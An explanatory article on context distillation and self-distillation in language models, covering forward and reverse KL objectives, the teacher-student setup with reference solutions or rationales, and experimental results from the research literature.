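# Context distillation and self-distillation: training a language model to match its own outputs after the context is removed

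## What it means to train a model to match itself without its context

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a certain text in its prompt as it does when the text is there. This text, called the context, can be a set of instructions, some worked examples, a document, the solution to a problem, or reasoning that the model has just written. The model's predictions with the context are the training target for its predictions without it, so no stronger model has to supply the right answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) introduced the name for a way to do without a long prompt. Other researchers have since used the same idea to make models skip their written reasoning and to train them on mathematics problems that come with a solution.

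*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) applies this method to addition. The model could add 8-digit numbers by working from right to left and writing down each digit and carry, but it failed when it had to answer at once. An immediate answer must begin with the leading digit, which can depend on a carry from the units column. In 36,482,915 + 23,517,087 = 60,000,002, the leading digit is 6 instead of 5 only because 5 + 7 in the units column starts a carry that runs the whole length of the sum. Snell, Klein and Zhong had the model solve many sums with written steps, kept only the final answers, and trained it to give those answers straight after the question. Its accuracy on immediate answers rose from zero to about 95%.

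The teacher is the model with the context in its input, and the student is the model without it. The same network can be both. Researchers call it internalisation when the student learns to behave without the context as the teacher does with it. A rationale is the written steps that come before an answer.

### Comparing two predictions

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. Before producing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. The model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

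Suppose the teacher has worked through the sum above and assigns probabilities of 0.9 to 6 and 0.1 to 5 for the leading digit of its answer. (After a correct rationale, a real model would be much more certain.) We can train the student on a hard label, which is only the digit the teacher writes, usually 6, or on a soft label, which is the whole distribution, including the 0.1 on the wrong digit.

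The usual measure of how far a student is from a soft label is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher's distribution $p$ and a student's distribution $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. If the student is still guessing, with 0.5 on each digit, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. If training brings the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.037. For a whole answer, one adds up or averages the divergences at its tokens.

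The order of the two distributions matters, and exchanging $p$ and $q$ changes the first figure from 0.368 to 0.511. The formula above, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, is the forward KL, and the exchanged version is the reverse KL. When the student cannot match its teacher exactly, minimizing the forward KL produces a different student than minimizing the reverse KL.

Hard labels train the student toward the same target as soft labels, but with more noise. If the teacher answers one question repeatedly and the student trains on each sampled digit, the average loss is $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$. This equals the forward KL plus the entropy of $p$, which the student cannot change. The average gradient is therefore the same, but any one sample may be the unlikely 5. Snell and colleagues considered training on single samples wasteful and noisy for this reason, so they matched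 distributions instead. Storing a probability for every token in a vocabulary of some 50,000 to 100,000 at every position takes a lot of memory, so they approximated each soft label with 100 sampled tokens.

### From two models to one

Distillation originally involved two different models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to replace a large network, or an average of several, with a small one that is cheaper to run. They trained the small network on the large one's soft labels, because these hold information that the correct answer alone lacks. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far higher one than its probability of being a carrot, and such ratios show how the large network generalises. To keep the small probabilities from vanishing in the loss, Hinton and colleagues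 divided the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A higher $T$ gives a flatter distribution. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one made 146 with ordinary training. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's predictions at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single offset in its output, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to pictures of other digits.

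In that arrangement, both networks receive the same picture but make different predictions because their weights differ. In context distillation, as Snell and colleagues point out, the two copies start with the same weights but receive different inputs. If their inputs were also the same, $p$ would equal $q$ at every token, the KL divergence would be zero, and training would change nothing. The training signal therefore comes entirely from the context's effect on the predictions, and a token whose probabilities the context doesn't change contributes no gradient at first.

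The loss also doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so training moves the student towards any mistakes the context causes as readily as towards any improvements.

### The 2021 formulation

Askell and colleagues used a prompt of about 4,600 words, consisting of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt made their models behave more like that assistant, but it took up much of the context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once) and required extra computation every time it was used.

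The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on the prompt, which means continuing its training with the fourteen conversations as the text to predict. But fourteen conversations are a tiny dataset, and a model that trains hard on so little may lose other abilities. A more basic objection is that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce text like the prompt, $C$, while prompting leaves the model unchanged and has it predict what comes after $C$. The paper illustrates this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list becomes very good at counting once a sequence has started, but nothing in that training teaches it to start with 64 when there is no prompt, and in the paper's small test it never learned to.

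What they wanted was the second effect without the prompt. They therefore trained on the loss

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the initial model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $X$ is other text, drawn from a large corpus. The prompt never appears as something to predict. It acts only through the changes it makes to the predictions for $X$. How much this gains over plain fine-tuning depends on how people then use the model, since most of the advantage disappeared in their tests once they put a short prompt in front of both versions.

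"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", the paper that named context distillation, describes how this was done in practice. The researchers placed the prompt before passages of text, half from general training data and half from Stack Exchange questions and answers, and ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, over the result. For each token they stored the 50 highest log-probabilities and grouped all other tokens into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size on these stored predictions. Only the largest student therefore learned from itself in the strict sense, since the smaller ones learned from a larger model that was also given the prompt.

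### Four components

The 2021 loss has one fixed prompt and compares predictions on all of the text after it. That does not cover the addition example, in which the teacher writes something that the student must leave out. Snell and colleagues generalised the method so that whoever runs it specifies four things:

- an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which supplies raw inputs $x$, such as random sums or film reviews;
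- a teacher template, which turns $x$ into the teacher's prompt, usually by adding instructions, explanations or examples;
- a student template, which turns $x$ into the student's shorter prompt;
- an answer extractor $f$, which picks out of the teacher's output $y$ the part that the student has to produce.

The teacher's weights $\theta_0$ stay fixed, and training looks for student weights $\theta$ that maximise

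$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid T_{\text{teacher}}(x))}\big[\log P_\theta\big(f(y)\mid T_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\big].$$

The inputs need no correct answers and can come from a rule, a pool of unlabelled text, or a language model. The student template usually keeps a few words about the task, because a film review alone does not show whether the model should judge its tone or summarise it. The Anthropic method is the special case in which the student template adds nothing and the extractor removes nothing.

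Three quite different kinds of training fit this description:

| Missing from the student's input | Teacher has | Student has | The loss compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rules for labelling languages, and a text | The text | The label |
| Rationale | A sum, and the steps it has just written | The sum | The final answer |
| Reference solution | A problem and its solution | The problem | Every token of an attempt |

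Thinking Machines, an AI company, gives an example of the instruction case in *Prompt Distillation*, a documentation page for its training service. The teacher's prompt lists two-letter language codes and rules for awkward inputs such as computer code. Given a line of Japanese, the teacher returns "ja", and the student trains to return "ja" from the line alone.

When the context is a rationale, the teacher generates it itself. Its reasoning steps are already in its input when it predicts the answer, and they affect the prediction just as an instruction would. The extractor then removes those steps.

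*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the context is a reference solution. The problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student receives only the problem, while the teacher's prompt also contains the solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which equals 14 at x = 2) and a request to solve the problem afresh after understanding the solution. The student then writes an attempt, and the teacher computes its own next-token distribution at each position in that attempt, without writing a solution itself. This differs from the 2022 scheme in that the text comes from the student, but the templates serve the same purpose.

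A single expression covers all three cases. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) has it as the common objective for methods in which the student writes the text. Without the averaging over examples it is

$$\sum_t D\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\;\|\;p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $c$ is the context, $x$ the question, $y_{<t}$ the part of the scored text before token $t$, and $D$ the KL divergence or a similar divergence. The bar over $\theta$ means that the update treats the teacher's weights as constants, so the student learns to match the teacher, not the reverse. In the sum example, $c$ is the rationale and $y$ the answer. In the derivative example, $c$ is the solution and $y$ the student's attempt. The context can also be created after the attempt. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026)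 give the teacher a step-by-step critique of the student's attempt.

### Names for the method, and an older relative

Much the same procedure goes by several names. Thinking Machines uses "prompt distillation" and "context distillation" as synonyms. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) use the 2021 loss, minimising the divergence between the original model with a prompt and a new model without it, on text that the prompted model writes. They add that stopping training early produces a "half-baked" model, in which the prompt has only part of its usual effect. An early paper by Choi and colleagues used the name "prompt injection", which now generally means an attack that hides hostile instructions in a model's input.

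Zhao and colleagues use the name "on-policy self-distillation", where "on-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also allows the teacher to be a different, larger model, so *When Context Returns* (2026) presents that method as the more general one. Ye and colleagues use "self-distillation" only when the teacher and student share weights throughout training. By default, their teacher starts with the student's weights and then either stays frozen or is occasionally updated to match the student, which they call "teacher-student distillation". In the wider sense, both setups are self-distillation because the teacher and student start with the same weights.

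The idea of a teacher with extra information predates today's language models. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed that training examples should come with explanations, comments or comparisons that won't be available when the system is in use. They called this information "privileged", having first called it "hidden". In one of their examples, summarised by Gavrilov (2012) in *SVM+*, the task is to predict the outcome of a treatment after a year from a patient's current symptoms. Records of past patients also include their symptoms at three, six and nine months, which help in training but aren't available when a doctor makes the prediction.

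A reference solution is privileged in this sense. A system prompt strictly isn't, because its owner could keep supplying it and removes it only to save compute, although *When Context Returns* counts both as "privileged context". In practice, the prompted model remains available as an alternative to a student that has absorbed the prompt, while no reference solution is available for a new problem.

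*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) combined this idea with Hinton's. Its procedure trains a teacher on the privileged descriptions, computes the teacher's soft labels, and trains a student on the ordinary inputs with a mixture of those soft labels and the true labels. For example, the ordinary input might be a biopsy image and the privileged one an oncologist's report. The student never has to reconstruct the report from the image, which is probably harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous. A student in context distillation likewise has to match the effect of the missing text but doesn't have to be able to recite it.

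Lopez-Paz and colleagues also argued that a student can learn faster through a teacher than on its own if the teacher's error shrinks like 1/n with the number of examples n, while the student's error alone shrinks like 1/√n. This also requires soft labels to speed up the student's learning. They assumed these rates rather than deriving them, and their teacher has to learn its task from the privileged descriptions. A language model can skip that stage because it can use a solution or instructions as soon as the text is in its prompt.

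## What the divergence can and cannot transfer

Even with the same loss function, how closely a student can match its teacher depends on what the context adds to the question. A system prompt is the same for every question, so the student can match the teacher exactly. The solution to a mathematics problem changes from problem to problem, but it follows from the problem, so an exact match is possible with enough computation. A customer's account balance also changes, but the student can't work it out from the question "What is my balance?", so an exact match is impossible.

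### Fixed, derivable and missing context

If the context never changes, the teacher has one next-token distribution for each combination of question and partial answer, and a student with the right weights could reproduce it. Bhargava and colleagues used a set of worked examples as the context, and their students, without seeing the examples, scored within 1.4% of the prompted model's accuracy on six benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, science and common sense.

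Distillation can even transfer facts that are new to the model if the context is fixed. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) gave the teacher a document of 64 lines, each pairing a key with a random code that could not be worked out from the key. When the codes were short, students trained with forward KL recalled them as well as the teacher did with the document in its prompt. The students could store the document's contents in their weights because every question used the same document.

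*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) sorts earlier work by whether the context holds a static instruction, reasoning, or new knowledge. What a student can match depends less on the type of content than on whether the context can vary while the question stays the same.

Training may not find a match even when one exists. When Cho and colleagues replaced the code list with real research papers, they scored answers to questions about the papers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.148 before training and 0.764 with the paper in its prompt. Their best trained student reached 0.558.

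When the context is derivable, the obstacle is computation. The written steps for a sum follow from the two numbers, but a network may not be able to work through them internally. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes a similar case from robotics, in which a driving program that knows the exact layout of the street can teach one that has only a camera, because the student can recover the layout from the image. The paper's rule is that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. This is slightly too strict, since the student only needs to match the information's effect.

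More computation does not help when the student's input lacks the facts it needs. Suppose two customers ask for their balance in the same words, and the teacher, which has their records, answers £40 to one and £900 to the other. The student receives the same input both times, so it must give both customers the same distribution over answers. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, distinguish missing facts from limited computation. They prove that any predictor has an unavoidable error rate if the answer depends on facts outside its input, but they only assume that some procedures are beyond a network of limited size. The proof also requires the facts to vary. A price list that never changed would be a fixed context, and a model could learn it as Cho's students learned the codes.

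Reference solutions are harder to classify. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats them as missing information, because a problem has several valid solutions and the student can't tell which one the teacher was shown. That reasoning applies to the choice of method and wording, but not to the final answer, which the problem determines. A teacher with a solution in its prompt therefore makes some predictions the student could work out for itself and others it could only guess.

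### The best student when contexts vary

What does training do when no exact match exists? Hold the question and the text so far fixed, and let context $c$ occur with probability $r(c)$. The teacher's distribution given $c$ is $p_c$, the student's only distribution is $q$, and the average of the teacher's distributions is $\bar p(v)=\sum_c r(c)\,p_c(v)$. Since $\log\frac{p_c}{q}=\log\frac{p_c}{\bar p}+\log\frac{\bar p}{q}$, the average forward KL splits in two:

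$$\mathbb{E}_c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_c\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_c\,\|\,\bar p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

Only the last term depends on the student, and it is zero when $q=\bar p$. The best student therefore predicts the average of what the teacher would predict under each context. Training cannot reduce the other term, which is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the context. It measures how much knowing the context would reduce uncertainty about the token. Yang and colleagues derive this result, as do *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) and *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026). Feng and colleagues add that the target is still $\bar p$ when the network is too limited to represent it. The best student is then the closest distribution to $\bar p$ that the network can produce.

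Reverse KL has a different optimum, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-OPD*, work out. Averaging the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, and rescaling so that the result sums to one, gives the normalised geometric mean

$$g(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_c\log p_c(v)\big),\qquad Z=\sum_v \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_c\log p_c(v)\big),$$

and the loss becomes

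$$\mathbb{E}_c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_c)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,g)-\log Z.$$

The best student is now $g$, and the remaining loss is $-\log Z$, which is zero if the teacher's distributions are all identical and grows as they overlap less.

For example, a question might have two possible answers, A and B, and two equally likely rationales. The teacher might give A a probability of 0.9 after one rationale and 0.2 after the other.

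| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one rationale | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Teacher, other rationale | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Best student, forward KL | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.275 nats |
| Best student, reverse KL | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.347 nats |

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The forward figure is the plain average. For the reverse figure, the geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 for A and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283 for B. Dividing A's mean by their sum, $Z$ = 0.707, gives the reverse figure, 0.60.

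The forward student is less certain than its teacher. Its entropy is 0.688 nats, compared with an average of 0.413 for the two teacher distributions, and the difference is exactly the 0.275 nats of divergence that training can't remove. Hossain and colleagues prove that such a student can never be more certain than its teacher is on average.

The two optima are close here, but they differ widely when one context gives an answer almost no probability. If the second rationale gave A a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, the forward student would put 0.45 on A and the reverse student would put 0.09 on it. The reverse student's probability is lower because it comes from a geometric mean, which is high only for tokens that are likely under every context.

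For fixed and derivable contexts, there is only one $p_c$ to average, so both directions of the divergence have the same optimum, where the remaining loss is zero. The choice of direction can still change how training approaches that optimum.

Yang and colleagues looked for the remaining loss in practice. When their teacher had reference solutions, the divergence between student and teacher dipped in the first few steps and then stayed close to its initial value. When a separate teacher received the same input as the student, the divergence fell steadily. Missing information would explain the plateau, but so would a student that lacked the computation to derive the solution. In a similar set-up with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Hossain and colleagues found that the content of the solution accounted for only 29.6% of the initial divergence. Another 55.0% came from a template that put the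 teacher in thinking mode (the setting in which a model writes a long rationale before it answers), and 15.4% came from the instructions and layout around the solution. The template, instructions and layout are the same for every problem, so a student could in principle match their effect completely.

The floor also applies only over the whole population of problems and solutions. A training set usually pairs each problem with one solution, and a student can get below the floor on that set by memorising which solution goes with which problem. Yang and colleagues argue that training drifts toward this memorisation. They split the gradient from a single example into a part that all solutions share and a deviation specific to that example's solution. The deviations average to zero, but they persist as the student approaches $\bar p$ and the shared part fades.

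They connect this drift with their trained model's mentions of a "reference solution" it had not been given, which became more frequent over 100 training steps. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports students that wrote of "the given solution" when they had seen only the question. Averaging may explain this without any memorising, because every teacher with a solution in its prompt is somewhat likely to mention it, and an average keeps what the contexts have in common.

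### Averaging over the model's own rationales

If the context is a rationale $z$ that the model wrote itself, the average over contexts has a familiar meaning. For a final answer $a$ it is

$$\bar p(a\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z),$$

which is how often the model would arrive at $a$ if it reasoned through the question again and again. Majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy, samples many rationales and keeps the most frequent answer. A perfect forward-KL student would hold the expected vote shares in a single prediction. Since sampled hard labels give the same gradient on average, this is also the target that Snell and colleagues set for their addition student. Reverse KL has no such reading, because one rationale that nearly rules out an answer counts for more than one vote against it.

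A student that samples answers in the same proportions as its teacher is right as often as a single run of the teacher. If the student always picks its most probable answer instead, it gives the teacher's most common answer. Suppose the teacher gets a question right in 60% of its runs. Sampling is then right 60% of the time, while the most probable answer is right every time. But on a question where 30% of runs are right and 40% make the same mistake, the most probable answer is always wrong.

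*Transcendence* (2024) proves a version of this for a model trained on one noisy expert, which usually gives a correct answer and otherwise picks one at random. At a low enough sampling temperature, the trained model outperforms the expert. For many experts, the condition in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) is that their errors are uncorrelated. Rationales from a single model meet this condition where the model's mistakes are random, but not where they come from a misconception.

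The sum over rationales also appears when the teacher receives the correct answer and the student must write the rationale. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Token Rationality Optimization*, consider an ideal teacher whose distribution is $P(z\mid x,y)$, the probability of each rationale given that it ends in the correct answer $y$. They show that moving the student toward this teacher with forward KL has the same gradient as raising $\log P(y\mid x)$, and so the student's chance of reaching $y$ by any route. This is a good reason to expect such training to help with problems the student can sometimes solve. The ideal teacher is not available, so Zhu and colleagues instead put the answer in the prompt. A model told the answer may write a justification that does not resemble a way of finding it.

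### How each divergence moves a rare token

A network turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, and the gradient with respect to a logit shows how hard training pushes on that token. For the logit $z_v$ of token $v$, with the teacher's probabilities held constant,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=q_v-p_v,$$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=q_v\Big[\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\Big].$$

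Both follow from the rule that raising $z_v$ changes the probability $q_u$ at a rate of $q_u(1-q_v)$ if $u=v$ and $-q_uq_v$ otherwise. The factor $q_u$ cancels in the forward KL, because the student appears only inside a logarithm, but remains in the reverse KL.

Consider three tokens, where the teacher strongly prefers one that the student hardly considers:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
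|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 | +0.246 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.183 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.79 | −0.063 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative entry raises the token's logit. Forward KL lowers the first token's logit, raises the third's and barely changes the second's. Reverse KL pushes the third token about a twelfth as hard as forward KL does. It pushes the second token nearly three times harder than the third, even though the second is already within 0.01 of its target. If the student's probability for the third token were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the forward gradient would hardly change, but the reverse gradient would shrink to about −0.001, so reverse KL would barely raise the token until it became more likely.

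Common optimisers rescale gradients, so a twelvefold difference in the gradient doesn't necessarily make training twelve times slower. But reverse KL was still slower in the easiest version of the key-code test, where students trained with forward KL stopped improving within 100 steps and those trained with reverse KL were still improving at step 400. When Cho and colleagues drew the codes from a larger alphabet, which made each correct symbol less likely under the untrained student, reverse KL increasingly failed and forward KL did not. At that code length, it made little difference whether the teacher or the student had written the scored text. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the same reverse-KL gradient and suggests it may partly explain why forward KL did better in experiments where only the early tokens carried useful supervision.

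The reverse KL gradient contains a log-ratio that grows without limit when the student favours a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability, and this can make updates erratic. Each forward KL gradient stays between −1 and 1. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter students on 8-billion-parameter teachers, which is ordinary distillation rather than self-distillation. Across two learning rates and both sources of text, average accuracy on three reasoning tasks ranged from 71% to 73% with forward KL and from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

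### What the loss leaves free

The divergence compares probabilities at the scored tokens, so two sets of weights that give the same probabilities there have the same loss. If only the final answer to a sum is scored, a student might pass carries from digit to digit inside the network, recall memorised sums, or combine shortcuts that work on the training range. All of these methods would achieve the same loss on the training sums but would give different answers on longer ones. Scoring every token of an attempt, as in training with reference solutions, also constrains the written steps, but it doesn't determine the internal computation that produces them or what the model does on text unlike anything in training.

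The loss also cannot distinguish between contexts that lead to the same predictions. Hossain and colleagues took student attempts that ended in a correct answer and measured how much the teacher's predictions changed when they replaced the reference solution in its prompt. They used total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Replacing the solution with one of the student's own failed attempts moved the predictions by 0.065, and leaving the space empty moved them by 0.051. Training on such text therefore teaches the student nearly the same thing whether or not the teacher has the solution.

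Any change the context makes to the teacher's output can transfer to the student, even if it is unwanted. Piskorz and colleagues instructed their teacher to reason in Spanish, and most of the students then answered in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own outputs mostly kept answering in English. The researchers suggest that once an answer has begun in English, the teacher still assigns reasonable probability to an English continuation. The student can reduce reverse KL by matching that continuation, without raising the low probability it gives to Spanish tokens.

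### The prompted teacher as a ceiling

A student trained to copy a frozen prompted model with a fixed context can at best match that model's output distribution. Learning stops once the two distributions match.

A student can be more accurate than a single run of its teacher if it learns the teacher's average distribution over answers and picks the most probable one, which works like a majority vote over many runs. The advantage disappears if the teacher also votes, so the student mainly saves the compute for the extra runs.

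Bhargava and colleagues trained a model to absorb a prompt of worked examples, then gave it the same prompt again. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, it scored 1.4 percentage points above the 79.6% that Meta, the original model's developer, had published for the original model with the same examples. It also improved on some of the other benchmarks. The result shows that a trained student can become a better teacher for another round, so a teacher that is updated along with the student sets no fixed limit on the student's performance. It doesn't show an unprompted student beating a prompted teacher, because this student had the examples in both its weights and its prompt.

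The limit comes from matching a single distribution, not from having only prompts to learn from, so changing the objective removes it. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, wrote one prompt that asks for safe behaviour and another that permits anything. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer under both, scored each answer by how much likelier it was under the safe prompt than under the permissive one, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This training keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two answers even after the model behaves as it would with the safe prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model won 47% of comparisons and lost 18% against what appears to be the base model with the safe prompt. It also beat a context-distilled version by 42% to 15%.

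When contexts vary, the ceiling can be far too high to be informative about the student. Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher can succeed every time and still teach the student nothing. In a simple version, a response consists of $T$ zeros and ones and is correct only if all of them are the same. The student picks each symbol at random, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or once in 512 tries for ten symbols. The teacher sees the student's finished response and repeats its last symbol in every position, which always succeeds. But that last symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it. Averaged over responses, the teacher therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, as the student already does, so distillation doesn't change the student.

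A teacher's own success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it teaches. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* likewise distinguishes how much a context helps a model that has it from how much it helps a student that will not have it. Feng and colleagues also state that the student makes real progress only if the teacher's predictions, averaged over contexts, shift probability toward tokens from which the current student is more likely to succeed when it continues without help.

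## Choosing the context and the practice inputs

Before training, developers must choose what text to show the teacher and on which inputs to compare teacher and student. The first test of a context is to run the model with and without it and see whether the answers improve, which takes little compute. With a fixed context and a frozen teacher, the teacher's prompted score is roughly the best the student can reach, so a context that doesn't help the teacher is unlikely to be worth distilling.

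### Testing the context on the teacher

Snell and colleagues ran this test on task instructions. They used an 11-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on more than 1,600 language tasks, and evaluated it on ten tasks held out from that training. The teacher's prompt described the task and gave two good and two bad sample answers, while the student saw only the input. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order. The teacher scored 43.4. The student scored 9.0 before distillation, with nothing in its input to indicate the task, and 34.7 afterwards, using about an eleventh of the teacher's tokens. Distillation closed three quarters of the gap, but much of the gain may come from learning which task to do, information that a short label in the prompt could have supplied.

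A second experiment removed only the explanations of why each sample answer was right or wrong, so the student kept the instructions and the sample answers. For each of the ten tasks, the researchers computed two gains over the score without explanations, one from adding explanations to the prompt and one from distilling them. The two gains had a correlation of 0.75, so tasks where explanations helped the teacher tended to be tasks where distillation helped the student. The design probably inflates that correlation. The researchers had picked five tasks where explanations helped the teacher most and five where they helped little, which widens the range of teacher gains. Both gains also subtract the same baseline, so a baseline that is low by chance on one task raises both.

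The test should include cases that the context is meant to leave alone. Snell and colleagues also distilled prompts that stated a changed fact and asked the model not to alter unrelated ones. They measured how often the model gave the right object a higher probability than the wrong one. On rewordings of the changed fact, the student's score rose from 34% to 79%, above its teacher's 73%. On neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, its score fell from 80% to 48%. The teacher scored only 58% on those, so testing the prompted model on them would have revealed the risk.

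Worked solutions easily pass the first test, but the result is harder to interpret. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models on problems that each model had failed in 12 attempts. With the solution in the prompt, success on new attempts rose from under 3% to 41% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 64% for the 4-billion one and 59% for the 8-billion one. But a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the supplied solution, and fewer than half were self-contained derivations.

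When the student writes the text, the teacher has to score an attempt it didn't write, which is a different skill from solving the problem. Qiu and Agarwal gave the models attempts that broke off just after an error, and showing them the solution raised the rate of recovery by 22 to 26 percentage points. Yet when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, the models with the solution flagged only 13% to 26% of the attempts that contained an error. Using the solution-informed predictions to choose between continuations of faulty attempts raised the smallest model's eventual success rate from 57% to 63%, but the two larger models showed no reliable gain. A teacher can evidently reach the right answer by starting again from the solution, even if its predictions don't show the student where the attempt went wrong.

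### Making practice inputs

Practice inputs should be ones where the context changes the teacher's predictions. Snell and colleagues generated random sums with a rule for their addition experiment and used existing task inputs for their work on explanations. For most of the other experiments, they showed the model a few sample inputs and had it write more. They usually trained for one pass over 4,096 inputs.

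Their text-to-SQL experiment shows how much these inputs can add. The task is to turn an English question about a database into a SQL query. For each database, they had four or eight questions with correct queries. They could either fine-tune a model directly on those pairs, or put the pairs in the teacher's prompt, have the model write new questions, and train the student on the teacher's predictions. The scores are the percentages of the model's queries that matched the correct one.

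| | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with examples in its prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| Student before training | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Student after direct fine-tuning | 13.4 | 18.9 |
| Student after distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |

The comparison gives direct fine-tuning an advantage, since the researchers reported its best result from 25 passes over the data. Eight pairs contain very little text to learn from, but the teacher can apply the pattern in them to many practice questions. The table also shows a limit of the first test. Four more examples added half a point to the teacher's score and almost six points to the student's.

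Practice inputs also affect what the student associates with the new behaviour. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues assigned a number to each of four classification tasks. The teacher saw a task's full instructions, and the student saw its number instead. After one round of training, they shuffled the numbers, trained again, and tested whether the student followed the new assignment.

Suppose 0 means "judge whether this text is positive" and 1 means "decide whether this text is about sport". If every practice input for task 0 is a film review and every input for task 1 is a news article, the student can ignore the number and identify the task from the type of text. Its loss would be the same either way, so training does not favour using the number.

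To tell them apart, the researchers also tested inputs with the wrong number. A student that follows the number should then do badly on the input's usual task.

| | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 49% | 48% |
| One type of input per task | 68% | 61% |
| All types of input for every task | 70% | 16% |

The teacher scored 81%. Mixing the inputs meant that only the number indicated which instructions the teacher had, and the student learned to use it. On the ordinary test, which uses the right number, the scores of a student that had mostly learned the shortcut and one that had mostly learned the rule would have differed by only two points. Mixing didn't remove the shortcut on every task, and accuracy with the wrong number was still 44% on one about story titles. A support assistant whose instructions apply only to business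 customers could learn a similar shortcut if all the business questions in the practice set are about invoices. The remedy is to include invoice questions from private customers and business questions about other things.

A context too long for the model's window can be distilled in parts. For four databases with long descriptions, Snell and colleagues could fit four examples into the prompt but not eight. They kept four in the student's prompt, gave the teacher random sets of four from the eight, and averaged the teacher's predictions over several sets. The share of correct queries rose from 14.2% to 16.2%, a small gain given the reported uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.6 points. This averaging suits independent examples but is riskier for a document in which one chapter depends on another, because no single teacher prompt contains both chapters.

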